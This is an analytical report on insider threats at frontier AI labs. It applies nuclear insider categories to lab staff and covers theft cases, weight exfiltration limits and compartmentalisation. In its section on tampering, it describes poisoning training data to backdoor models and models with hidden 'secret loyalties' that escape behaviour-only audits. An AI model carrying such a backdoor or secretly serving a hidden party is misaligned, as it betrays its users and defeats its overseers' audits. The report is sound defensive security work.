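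At the same hearing, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court. The next day, prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, and the court was due to consider the request on 3 December. Chhabria, the judge from the Ding case, has set the trial for 20 January 2027. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. The defence plans to seek a delay.

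If the allegations are true, Alfozan was an active non-violent insider who used his ordinary access to the building, and his knowledge of who met where, to reach conversations that his job did not entitle him to hear. Prosecutors have not charged an accomplice. His contacts in Saudi Arabia would make this a case of collusion only if they were working with him to get the recordings, which prosecutors have not charged.

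The allegations also show a weakness in scoring insiders by job. The illustrative table gave product staff a score of 1 for each attribute, which limited them to small-scale active conduct. A person with that profile could still have captured executives' conversations, including those about technical research and product plans. An assessor should count the rooms people can physically enter as well as the files they can open. However, Alfozan may have had more access than most product staff if he led a team.

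### The cases compared

The table includes the contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work in 2026. The entries for Alfozan describe what prosecutors allege.

| Case | Role | Attribute used | Category | Alone or with help | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 (convicted of trade secret theft) | Infrastructure engineer | Access, with technical knowledge | Active non-violent | Copied files alone; another person scanned his badge | Designs and software for AI supercomputers |
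| LLaMA, Meta, 2023 (leaker unidentified) | Probably an approved outside recipient | Access | Active non-violent | Unknown | Model weights |
| Mistral, 2024 (the company's account) | Employee of a customer | Access | Active non-violent | No known helper | Model weights, in compressed form |
| Anthropic, 2026 (press account) | Contractors at data-labelling vendors | Access, with knowledge of a flaw | Active non-violent | A few people; cooperation unclear | Use of models, including Mythos Preview |
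| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 (alleged; pleaded not guilty) | Product team engineer | Access to the building, with knowledge of meetings | Active non-violent | No accomplice charged | Executives' conversations |

All five cases are active and non-violent, and access was important in each. None depended on authority, since nobody in the table gave a false order or approved an improper transfer. The people involved were mostly ordinary engineers or outsiders with legitimate access, and none of those identified was an executive, security staff member or researcher.

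Misconduct would be hardest to find in the groups missing from the table, so their absence doesn't show that they are safer. A researcher, for example, can pass on a training method without copying a file, and when an executive misuses other people's access, the records may show only an employee following instructions.

### Undetected cases

A case becomes public only if someone discovers it and the news gets out, and in these five cases the insiders often helped expose themselves. Ding advertised his new company at an investor conference. Prosecutors say that Alfozan left his wallet and identification in a bag with a second recorder. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers put the weights on public websites, where the leaks could not be hidden. Anthropic's contractors were discovered through an outside tip. Someone who sold a file privately and stayed in the same job might never appear in the public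 record.

The lack of known passive insiders is weak evidence that there are none, because a conversation about a training method may leave no trace on company systems. The lack of known violence is stronger evidence, because an employer would usually notice an assault. Sabotage falls somewhere in between, since a training run that produces a poor model might have been sabotaged or might have an ordinary bug.

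Nobody knows what share of insider thefts companies and police discover. If they discover half, two criminal cases imply about four thefts; if they discover one in twenty, about forty. These estimates also leave out cases that a company found and settled privately, which it might prefer if a trial would expose its secrets or alarm its investors. Disputes over staff who moved to rivals, and dismissals for disclosing information, add to the known incidents but do not show how many thefts remain unknown to the public.

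Another way to estimate the risk of theft is to start with the number of trusted people. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and worked on its report about securing weights, imagined a lab where 50 employees can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent confident that each one would not steal them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is almost two-thirds.

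The calculation shows why a lab should keep the list of people with access short. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the result depends on how trustworthy each person is assumed to be. If each person were 99.9 per cent trustworthy, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 5 per cent. Nevo's example also has no time limit and treats employees as independent, although one outside recruiter might approach several of them. The known cases are not enough to determine which figure is closer. No conviction in the table is for the theft of weights by a lab's own employee, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many people have had full access and for how long.

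The cases that do become public can also look different once a court examines them, so press reports from the first week of a case are a poor basis for classifying anyone. In the Ding case, a judge overturned half of the 14 convictions. When prosecutors announced the charge in the Alfozan case, the attorney general described an attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications." A month later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage.

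Both defendants are foreign nationals with business ties abroad, but their cases are weak evidence about who is likely to steal. US authorities treat AI technology as a matter of national security and have reason to pursue cases with a foreign connection. An American engineer who took the same files to an American competitor might face only a civil suit. Two defendants would also be too few to support a conclusion about nationality even if prosecutors had chosen them at random.

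## What can a researcher give away by talking?

A researcher who knowingly tells a rival company or a foreign intelligence service what he has learned at work looks like a passive insider, the IAEA's term for an insider adversary who only supplies information. Whether the term fits depends on what he gives away.

A researcher knows algorithmic insights, such as an unpublished training method, and facts about the lab itself, such as which team works on what, where the code is stored and who approves requests to see it. A competitor might pay for an insight even if it had no plan to break into the lab or its systems. Knowledge of the lab's systems and defences is useful mainly to someone who plans to act against the lab.

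### What an insight is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which developers use them. Training insights include the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla finding that developers had been building models too large for their computing budgets and training them on too little data. Other insights improve a model after its main training. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. The rest make finished models cheaper to run or more capable in use.

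All of these examples are now public, but they show how much an idea can be worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, not counting new chips.

### Why insights are hard to guard

Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks:

- Size: a tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
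- The number of people who need it: each additional engineer who must know a technique to apply it is another person who could disclose it.
- Where it exists: the same training recipe may be in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, and a lab has to protect all three.
- Visibility from outside: competitors can infer some techniques from a model's outputs, speed or test results, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

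The insights most worth asking a researcher about are probably small ones that outsiders cannot see, since a spy has little reason to bribe someone for a technique that anyone can infer from the product. Nobody can recite a whole training pipeline in conversation, but a researcher could describe the main idea behind it, and the listener's own engineers could then write the code.

A researcher could also describe what failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted from their discussions with experts that an insight in the form of an idea could be shared in a 30-minute call, and that knowing what does not work is important. A rival that learns that a promising method failed in large training runs can avoid paying to repeat the failure.

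### What RAND's experts said

The evidence that talking is a leading risk comes mostly from expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists for a study that RAND published in July 2026. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The study covers 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight without authorisation. Participants judged whether each was feasible for adversaries at five levels of capability. The weakest adversary is roughly one person with some security expertise, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. The researchers combined the participants' yes-or-no ratings and converted them to a five-point scale.

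Of the 44 vectors, 38 came from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Three of the six new ones involve watching or listening to staff, and another involves getting them to reveal insights in conversation. A thief can't steal a huge file of weights by looking over someone's shoulder, but might learn a valuable technique that way.

Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence first. This category covers methods that work on people, including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job. Participants also worried about employees accidentally giving away secrets at conferences and social events.

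The panel had only twenty people, and its membership may have influenced the result. Three participants specialised in human intelligence attacks and most of the others in some branch of security, but only one specialised in AI research. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge whether a spy could get a researcher to talk than how much a rival could do with the information. But the agreement on human intelligence extended well beyond the three specialists, to people with no obvious professional reason to favour it.

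The ratings also describe what an adversary could do, not how often anyone does it. The study's entry on drawing out insights in conversation cites no case at an AI lab. A lab can reasonably use the study to decide that conversations belong in its threat assessment, but not to estimate how often it will lose secrets this way.

### When telling completes the theft

An employee at a nuclear plant can help an outsider steal uranium by telling him when the guards change shift. The outsider still has to enter the site, reach the uranium and get away, and plant security can stop him at any of these points. The IAEA's definition of a passive insider includes this later step, describing someone who provides information "to be used in performing a malicious act".

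If a researcher explains an unpublished training method to a competitor, the competitor has the method by the end of the conversation, and the lab is no longer the only one that has it. Nobody needs to break in afterwards, so the lab has no second chance to prevent the loss.

Describing how a lab checks requests for access is like describing a nuclear plant's defences. It gives the listener a plan, but someone must still carry it out. In the Alfozan case, for example, knowing where OpenAI's leaders met would have been little use without the recorder that prosecutors say he hid there. The lab can also make the leaked information out of date by changing the procedure, much as a plant can change its guard rota, whereas a competitor who learns a training method can keep using it whatever the lab changes.

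The IAEA recognises that information can be stolen, but it is concerned with what someone could do with it. *Security of Nuclear Information*, its 2015 guide, defines information as sensitive if disclosing it could compromise nuclear security or otherwise help someone carry out a malicious act. Examples include security arrangements, transport routes and details of personnel. A draft replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), excludes information that matters only to an operator's business or finances. An equivalent guide for AI labs would exclude a technique whose only effect is to halve the cost of training a model, although it might be the most valuable thing a researcher knows.

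### Does "passive" understate the harm?

On a strict reading, a researcher who knowingly tells a rival an insight is an active non-violent insider, like whoever put the LLaMA weights online, because he commits the theft himself, by deceit and without force. He counts as passive only if the malicious act is taken to be what the rival later does with the insight.

It is still useful in practice to call people who only talk "passive". They don't need to open a file or ask for approval, so controls designed to catch copying will probably miss them. If an assessor put them in the same category as employees who copy files, the lab might buy more monitoring software and assume it had dealt with both groups. It would be better to keep the label and record separately whether telling the information completes the theft.

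A researcher who explains how the lab trained a model is a "passive" insider, but may do more damage than an "active" one who steals that model's weights, so the labels should not be used to rank harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an insight can improve one generation of models after another. An adversary that had learned the core techniques of RLHF before they were published would not have gained a model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

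A passive insider at a nuclear plant can also cause terrible harm if what he says leads to the theft of weapons material, so the category doesn't measure damage. But that harm occurs only if someone else carries out the theft, and a lab that loses an insight may not have that protection.

The IAEA also expects a passive insider to stop if he would probably be identified, but he is unlikely to be identified from a conversation in a restaurant. The RAND framework includes "canary traps" in its fourth level of protection. The lab plants slightly different versions of a training recipe or document and watches for one to appear elsewhere. This could catch someone who talks as well as someone who copies files, if the talker repeats the altered detail. But the lab would have to avoid misleading its own researchers, and it would not detect the leak if a rival kept the recipe private.

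Some people in the industry seem to have underestimated how easily a rival can use what it learns without being noticed. A founder of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, told The Washington Times (2024) an insider's story about a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The story is third-hand and the lab is unnamed. The official's reasoning is poor in any case, because a company could use a stolen technique to save money on a model that looks nothing like the lab's.

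### Elicitation

A researcher can also give away an insight without meaning to. Elicitation is an intelligence technique in which an adversary draws out information through a seemingly innocent conversation. It can happen at a conference or dinner, or online in a technical forum or chat group. AI researchers make promising targets because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details are secret.

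A researcher who falls for this is an unwitting insider. A paid informant might say the same words to the same person, and the lab would lose just as much. But the prospect of prosecution, which may deter the informant, can't deter someone who has no idea that he is disclosing anything. Training and clear rules about what is secret should help the unwitting researcher, though an informant also learns from them what is worth selling.

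Other conversations are harder to classify. A researcher who boasts about a result at a party where nobody is trying to collect secrets is, like the Meta engineer, careless rather than unwitting. Another researcher might knowingly break a confidentiality rule to help a friend at a rival lab with a technical problem, and might regard this as ordinary kindness between colleagues. He would become an insider adversary if he knew the friend meant to use the answer against his employer and helped anyway.

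Nuclear organisations have a similar problem. In its 2025 draft, the IAEA warns that people may share sensitive information in casual conversation because the information is unlabelled and they do not understand its value. An operator cannot label what people know the way it labels a document, so the agency recommends general measures, such as training, even where technical controls may not work.

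The IAEA adds that a listener who hears enough may be able to infer the missing context. An adversary could therefore piece together an insight from several researchers, each of whom gave away a part that sounded harmless. This resembles protracted theft, but none of the researchers would need to know a theft was taking place.

### How long an insight stays valuable

Much of what a researcher could reveal will eventually become public anyway, because researchers publish papers, competitors study finished products, and separate teams often reach the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight gives its owner an advantage. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or other developers discover it independently, which may take weeks or years.

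How much a leaked technique saves a rival depends on how long the rival would have taken to find it independently. Suppose the technique cuts a fifth off the cost of a $100 million training run, and the rival starts such a run every six months. If the rival would have found the technique within a month, the leak might save it nothing. If finding it would have taken two years, the leak saves the rival $20 million on each of four runs, or $80 million in total.

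The recipient also needs chips, data and capable engineers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A small group that obtained a new method for training large models might have to sell it to a bigger developer. Techniques for improving finished models are an exception, since a small team can often apply them cheaply to models whose weights are public.

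These limits mean that a lab needs to worry about fewer conversations, but the loss still isn't trivial. Developers at the frontier can make the best use of an insight, but they are also the most likely to discover it soon themselves. Those furthest behind would take longest to discover it, but they may be unable to use it. A well-funded developer a year or so behind probably has the most to gain, because it has the chips and engineers but lacks the results.

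Secrecy can also keep a researcher's knowledge valuable for longer. According to The Washington Times, Google DeepMind told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published its work because of concerns about how China would use it. If labs publish less, rivals have to wait longer for the same ideas, and a researcher who talks becomes more valuable to them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Keeping researchers quiet probably has the same limit, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks of secrecy.

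### The cost of compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation means giving people only the information their work requires. It protects against both informants and unwitting insiders, because people can't reveal what they don't know. RAND's experts strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on it.

The lower levels of protection affect researchers only slightly. The third level adds formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements, and researchers begin to notice the constraints. At the fourth, two authorised people must approve a request from Dr. Chen, a fictional researcher who wants to know how a training recipe depends on its data. Staff with access to insights also need permission for foreign travel, and the lab reviews papers and posts that might touch on sensitive work.

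At the fifth level, Dr. Chen would not know who worked on the recipe, so she could not ask them. Her request would go through administrators who are not cleared to read its technical content. The lab might require researchers in the most sensitive compartments to live on site, and they could not belong to a second compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this last restriction particularly difficult for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Separate teams might also unknowingly repeat each other's failed experiments.

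Such restrictions would also make hiring harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the scientists developing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. It quotes Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, as saying that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The article also reports that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China. RAND's fifth level would restrict certain insights to people cleared under a single country's system, which could exclude many of these researchers.

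Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most lab staff don't need to read the full weights of a frontier model. That is less reassuring for insights, which many researchers have to know and discuss. The later study finds that protecting insights requires broader restrictions on daily work than protecting weights does.

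RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive. The study does not estimate the cost of the lost research.

If a lab's algorithms improved at the historical rate for the whole field, the computing power it needed for a given result would fall by a factor of roughly eight in two years. If compartmentalisation slowed that progress by 10 per cent, the factor would be about 6.5, and the lab would need about 23 per cent more computing power. Leaking one technique that halves the computing power a rival needs could be worse than that, but leaking several minor techniques that the rival was about to discover might not be. Nobody has measured how much compartmentalisation slows progress, so a lab would have to test the rules on its own teams before relying on such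 figures.

Knowledge of defences is much easier to restrict. A researcher can design a better training method without knowing how the lab monitors its staff or who else can open a repository, so a lab can withhold most of this information from researchers without slowing their work. The engineers who run the monitoring and access systems still need it.

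## What can infrastructure and platform engineers do?

An infrastructure engineer can give away secrets in conversation, as a researcher can, but could also copy model weights, weaken a protection so that someone else can get in, or alter the data, code or training run that produces a model. Any of the last three acts would make the engineer an active non-violent insider in the IAEA's terms.

Infrastructure and platform engineers need a lot of access to do their work. Storage engineers move weights between data centres and delete old checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Cluster engineers restart failed jobs and replace machines that hold weights in memory. Pipeline engineers change the code that feeds data into a training run, and serving engineers load complete models onto the machines that answer customers. According to OODA Loop's *Google employee charged with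 stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), prosecutors said Ding's work on data-centre software gave him access to Google's AI models as well as its hardware. The files he took, however, concerned infrastructure.

Harmful acts by these engineers can look like maintenance. Anyone watching Smirnov weigh uranium at Luch would have seen a man doing his job, and a lab may learn even less from a log entry. The entry might show only that an engineer's account copied a large file from one system to another, which also happens whenever the lab opens a data centre. To distinguish theft from maintenance, the lab has to know why the engineer copied the file.

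One solution is to make copying rare and easy to count. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each copy of the full weights. The approvers also set the number of copies in advance, and the lab records each transfer. An unapproved copy is then suspicious whatever explanation the engineer gives.

Such rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. When a service fails, the engineer on call may want broad permissions immediately and expect to explain why later. RAND's highest level of protection would forbid him from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, a rule few companies with paying customers would accept willingly.

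### Copying the weights

Copying weights corresponds to stealing nuclear material. Uranium is radioactive, so a plant can check for it at the exits. Weights have no physical bulk, but the file is very large, so a lab can monitor or block large transfers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that drew on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Later work on lab security builds on this framework.

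SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Researchers at an SL2 lab can put the weights on other servers, so the lab may have several copies it does not track. SL3 is the first level designed to stop a disgruntled employee. The lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff use them through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out. At most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies.

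### How long a theft takes

Weight files can be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers notes that copying one would be trivial for somebody with unthrottled access. The table shows how much difference a limit on outgoing data makes. It assumes a weight file of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), a size some frontier models had reached by 2024, and a design document of 2 megabytes, about the size of a report with a few diagrams. The daily limit is invented, while the hourly limit is RAND's example for a server that holds weights.

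| Rate at which data can leave | Model weights (1 terabyte) | Design document (2 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 0.002 seconds |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 17 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | About 285 years | 5 hours |

At the fastest transfer rate, an engineer could take the weights abruptly. An alert would help only if someone read it and cut the connection within 17 minutes.

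A limit of 10 gigabytes a day makes the theft protracted and gives the lab many more chances to notice it. If the lab had a 3 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, its chance over 100 days would be about 95 per cent. That estimate is optimistic because it treats each day as an independent chance, whereas monitoring software that accepts the traffic as normal on the first day will probably keep accepting it.

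Luch wrote off uranium losses below a certain size, and Smirnov's thefts stayed within that allowance. A daily data limit could have the same weakness if the lab treats everything below it as harmless. The lab should also add up the data that leaves over many months. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, or under 10 gigabytes for the file in the table.

Another of RAND's suggestions is hard to reconcile with that figure. It would give each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60 per cent of a 1-terabyte file. The two suggestions agree only for a model of about 60 terabytes, so a lab with a smaller model would need smaller quotas or fewer accounts.

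Protracted theft is also less rewarding with weights than with uranium. Smirnov's first 50 grams were as useful as his last, but a thief with a tenth of a weight file may not be able to run the model. However, RAND warns that compressed or partial copies can still be useful, and advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. On that assumption, the 100 days in the table become ten.

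The lab may also release a better model before a slow thief has finished stealing the current one. That would reduce the stolen model's commercial value, but not the harm someone could do with it. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Nevo said he worried most about people using a model "to do something terrible".

### What a data limit protects

A limit on outgoing data protects little besides very large files, such as model weights. The design document would use 0.02 per cent of the 10-gigabyte daily allowance, and a 5-gigabyte codebase would take half a day. The files Ding took about Google's infrastructure were closer to these than to a set of weights. Even RAND's stricter hourly limit would delay the document by only five hours, and hardly anyone could do ordinary office work under it. A lab has to rely mainly on compartmentalisation to protect algorithmic insights.

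A lab cannot put a single limit on the data leaving the whole company. In a 2024 interview, Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of output a day, which is 12.5 gigabytes. A company-wide limit of 10 gigabytes a day would have shut down the product. The lab would need a separate limit for each group of machines that holds a copy of the weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Nevo believes better tools could reduce the disruption. For example, a chart sent as a picture uses a lot of data, but the server could send only the numbers and let the researcher's computer draw the chart. That seems plausible for charts, but labs would have to build such tools for many kinds of research before they knew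 how much work the limits still prevented.

The engineers a limit is meant to restrain may also manage it. At SL4, RAND therefore puts the limit in the hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data. An engineer can't replace a cable remotely, and other people may see him doing it in person.

Confidential computing would reduce the number of people who can read the weights. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, which runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Nevo noted that the lab still has to trust the people who set up the system and approve the code. At most labs, those people would presumably include platform engineers.

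### Leaving a door open

An engineer can help a thief without touching the weights, for example by loosening an access rule, leaving a copy in a less protected place or putting off a security update. The nuclear counterpart is opening a door or ignoring an alarm, as the guard did when thieves took naval fuel in Russia in 1993. Security staff could do this more directly because they control a lab's alarms and logs, but infrastructure engineers build and maintain many of its access controls.

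The same weakness can also arise by accident. RAND lists incorrect configuration and extra, less secure copies of data among the ways an attacker might reach weights. It cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 38 times the size of the weight file in the table.

When a storage system is exposed, the engineer's insider category depends on what he did and why. If he exposed it to let an accomplice in, he is active and non-violent. If he found it already exposed and told an accomplice, he is passive. If he changed the setting because of a convincing but false request, he is unwitting. If he simply made a mistake, he fits none of the categories.

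Doing nothing can also count as active conduct. An engineer who deliberately leaves a known flaw in place for an accomplice is in much the same position as the guard who ignored the alarm. This would be very hard to prove, because most engineering teams have a long list of unfixed problems. One deliberate weakness may not look unusual in machine learning software, which Nevo described as "shockingly insecure". Nevo said that the documentation for some of it warns against using it in a secure environment.

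At SL3, RAND recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a trusted reference copy. The lab has to correct any difference, whether it came from a breach or a mistake, and can do so without deciding what the engineer intended. Changes to sensitive code also need approval from at least two people, which should catch many honest errors and some deliberate ones.

It would make sense for a lab to let engineers report errors without blame, but to look more closely when the same person keeps exposing the same valuable asset or when somebody has concealed a change. If the lab investigates every mistake as possibly deliberate, engineers may start to hide their mistakes, and the weaknesses will last longer. But assuming that every weakness is accidental would make it easy for a dishonest engineer to pass off sabotage or theft as a mistake.

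### Tampering with a model

Limits on outgoing data don't stop an engineer from damaging a model, because the engineer doesn't need to take any data out of the lab. Such damage corresponds to sabotage at a nuclear facility. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not sabotage.

Others have since extended the framework. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft, and the programme includes personnel security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the first revision of a standard for protecting AI systems at that level, published in May 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants working on a standard that includes insider security. Brass-Gershovich and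 colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic insights, but they still deal mainly with disclosure.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the fullest account of tampering. It defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour, and argues that integrity has no framework equivalent to RAND's. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker's interests.

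An infrastructure engineer could also sabotage the systems that train a model. Banerjee and Aarne do not analyse this in detail, but they consider it "quite plausible" that someone would introduce bugs or inefficiencies to slow AI development. If a bug made a cluster 5 per cent less productive, a 90-day training run would take almost 95 days, and a $100 million run would cost about $5 million more. Ordinary faults could easily have the same effect, so a lab might never learn that sabotage had slowed the run, whereas the damage at Doel was obvious at once.

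Direct changes to the weights are usually easier to detect. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and record the model's performance at each one, so a sudden decline is obvious. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about someone training a separate model and replacing the whole file with it. To prevent this, they recommend digitally signing each checkpoint and checking at every stage that the file is the one the previous stage produced.

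Changes to the training data are harder to find. Outsiders can plant harmful text on public websites and hope that a lab collects it. They have much less opportunity to tamper with the data for post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, because most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs insider access to tamper with post-training data, and they suspect that labs check it less carefully. An insider may also know how the lab filters its data.

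Tampering with a model may take little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears in response to a particular trigger. The same number was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest frontier models are probably far bigger, so the result may not hold for them. If it does, a larger model would be harder to steal but no harder to tamper with.

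A model could also be subverted to have a sophisticated secret loyalty, so that it looks for ways to advance somebody's interests in many different situations without waiting for a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models were not capable enough for this but might be soon. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with narrower loyalties and reports that they could escape audits that examine only a model's behaviour.

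An engineer who plants a backdoor is an active non-violent insider, but the harm may come long after he plants it. The oil at Doel drained in 37 minutes, whereas a backdoor could remain unused until the model was running in thousands of companies. By then the lab would need to know who had changed which data and when. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from, which would help the investigation even if they did not prevent the attack.

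Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attempt such attacks and nation states more likely, though a state could recruit an insider. These are judgements rather than measured rates. They expect the threat of prosecution to deter some employees, but they know of no court that has tested whether the main US computer fraud law applies to an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

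### Researchers with the same permissions

Many researchers could do the same things. Banerjee and Aarne discuss junior researchers and engineers together because both can have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights. Nevo said in his 2024 interview that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. He mentioned model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally. RAND says that many existing workflows, including those that use popular debugging and interpretability software, give users full access to the weights.

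At a lab like that, a researcher who can copy the full weights should score 3 for access, the same as an infrastructure engineer, rather than the 2 given in the illustrative table. Knowing which of the two jobs someone has would then help little in judging whether they could steal a model.

The difference between researchers' and infrastructure engineers' access should become clearer as a lab tightens its controls. Hundreds of people may need to use the weights but, as Nevo told AI Frontiers, most lab work does not require reading the weight file itself. A researcher could work through a restricted interface or, if she needed the whole file, in a secured room. Someone, usually an infrastructure engineer, would still have to set up the interface, maintain the storage and copy the weights to new data centres.

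Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights would greatly lower the risk of theft. If 300 people could copy them and each was 99.9 per cent trustworthy, the chance that at least one would steal them would be about 26 per cent. With RAND's limit of 20 people, it would be about 2 per cent. Like Nevo's original example, this calculation assumes that each person decides independently. A foreign intelligence service would also have fewer people to approach, so the lab would have to take more care over each of them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

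Engineers and researchers with identical permissions would still have different excuses for what they did. An engineer often has a good reason to move a complete model, while a researcher who did so might have to explain why. A researcher is in a better position to alter training data, because choosing it may be part of her job and she is more likely to know what effect a change will have. An engineer might easily break the pipeline but need a researcher's expertise to give the model a particular hidden behaviour. In a small team, one person may choose the data, write the pipeline and start the training run. An assessor should then give that person the higher of the two roles' scores for each attribute.

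## Where do security staff and executives fit?

Infrastructure engineers build many of the controls that protect a model. Security staff decide how to respond when one of those controls raises an alert, and executives can waive a control. Security staff and executives could both help someone steal the model's weights without opening the file themselves. Their authority matters more than their technical access, and misuse of it can look like ordinary work.

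### Security staff and alarms

The IAEA's examples of active non-violent conduct include disabling alarms, ignoring them and opening doors for outsiders. Unlike most employees, security officers are responsible for responding to alarms, so an insider in that role can ignore one just by doing the job badly.

At an AI lab, an alarm is usually an alert on an analyst's screen, such as a warning that an account has copied an unusual amount of data. Without moving any data, a dishonest analyst could close the alert as a false alarm or change the monitoring so that no alert appeared. The IAEA describes a nuclear equivalent, in which someone alters the detection level of a radiation monitor at an exit. The change alone may have acceptable consequences, but the operator may still have to treat it as unacceptable because it is so easy to make.

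If an analyst closes an alert to protect an accomplice, the act is hard to tell from an honest mistake, because most alerts are false. A supervisor who rechecks one closed alert in twenty, chosen at random, has a 5 per cent chance of seeing that one. A better check is for a second analyst to review every alert about the model weights, since these should be a small share of the total. The IAEA recommends the two-person rule partly because it can stop insiders tampering with protection systems. It also warns that the rule fails when the two people become complacent, for instance through long friendship, so managers should rotate the pairs.

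Security staff have even more freedom during an incident. The IAEA tells operators to assume, when writing their response procedures, that someone involved in the response could be the adversary. A member of the response team might create an emergency, or use an exercise, to disguise a malicious act. At an AI lab, an investigator looking into a suspected theft may also need to read the suspect's files, including research that the investigator could not otherwise see. The lab should record that access and end it when the case closes.

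### What a security employee can tell an outsider

The IAEA's definition of a passive insider fits a security employee better than a researcher, because a gap in monitoring, unlike a training method, is useless to an outsider until somebody exploits it. The IAEA says the response to a passive insider should depend on whether the operator detects him when he obtains the information, when he passes it on or when the investigation ends. Even if a security employee has already told an outsider about a gap, the lab may still have time to close it.

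One weakness in the access system could expose every project in the company, whereas a researcher may know only a few valuable methods. The IAEA advises operators to protect information about vulnerabilities heavily and divide it up. A lab could apply this to its security team, so that few people hold the full list of unfixed weaknesses. This is awkward in a small team, because an engineer fixing one weakness often needs to know about the others.

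Security staff may also know a lot about their colleagues. The IAEA recommends trustworthiness assessments that look for debts, addictions, grievances and anything else an adversary could use for blackmail. The resulting files would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. The files need at least as much protection as the list of technical weaknesses, including protection from the people who compile them.

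### Hanssen and Sullivan

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name two American spies, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, as examples of insiders whom an adversary paid or persuaded. Hanssen, who spied for money, worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for spies. Montes, whom they describe as recruited for her ideological views, was an intelligence analyst, so her position was closer to a researcher's.

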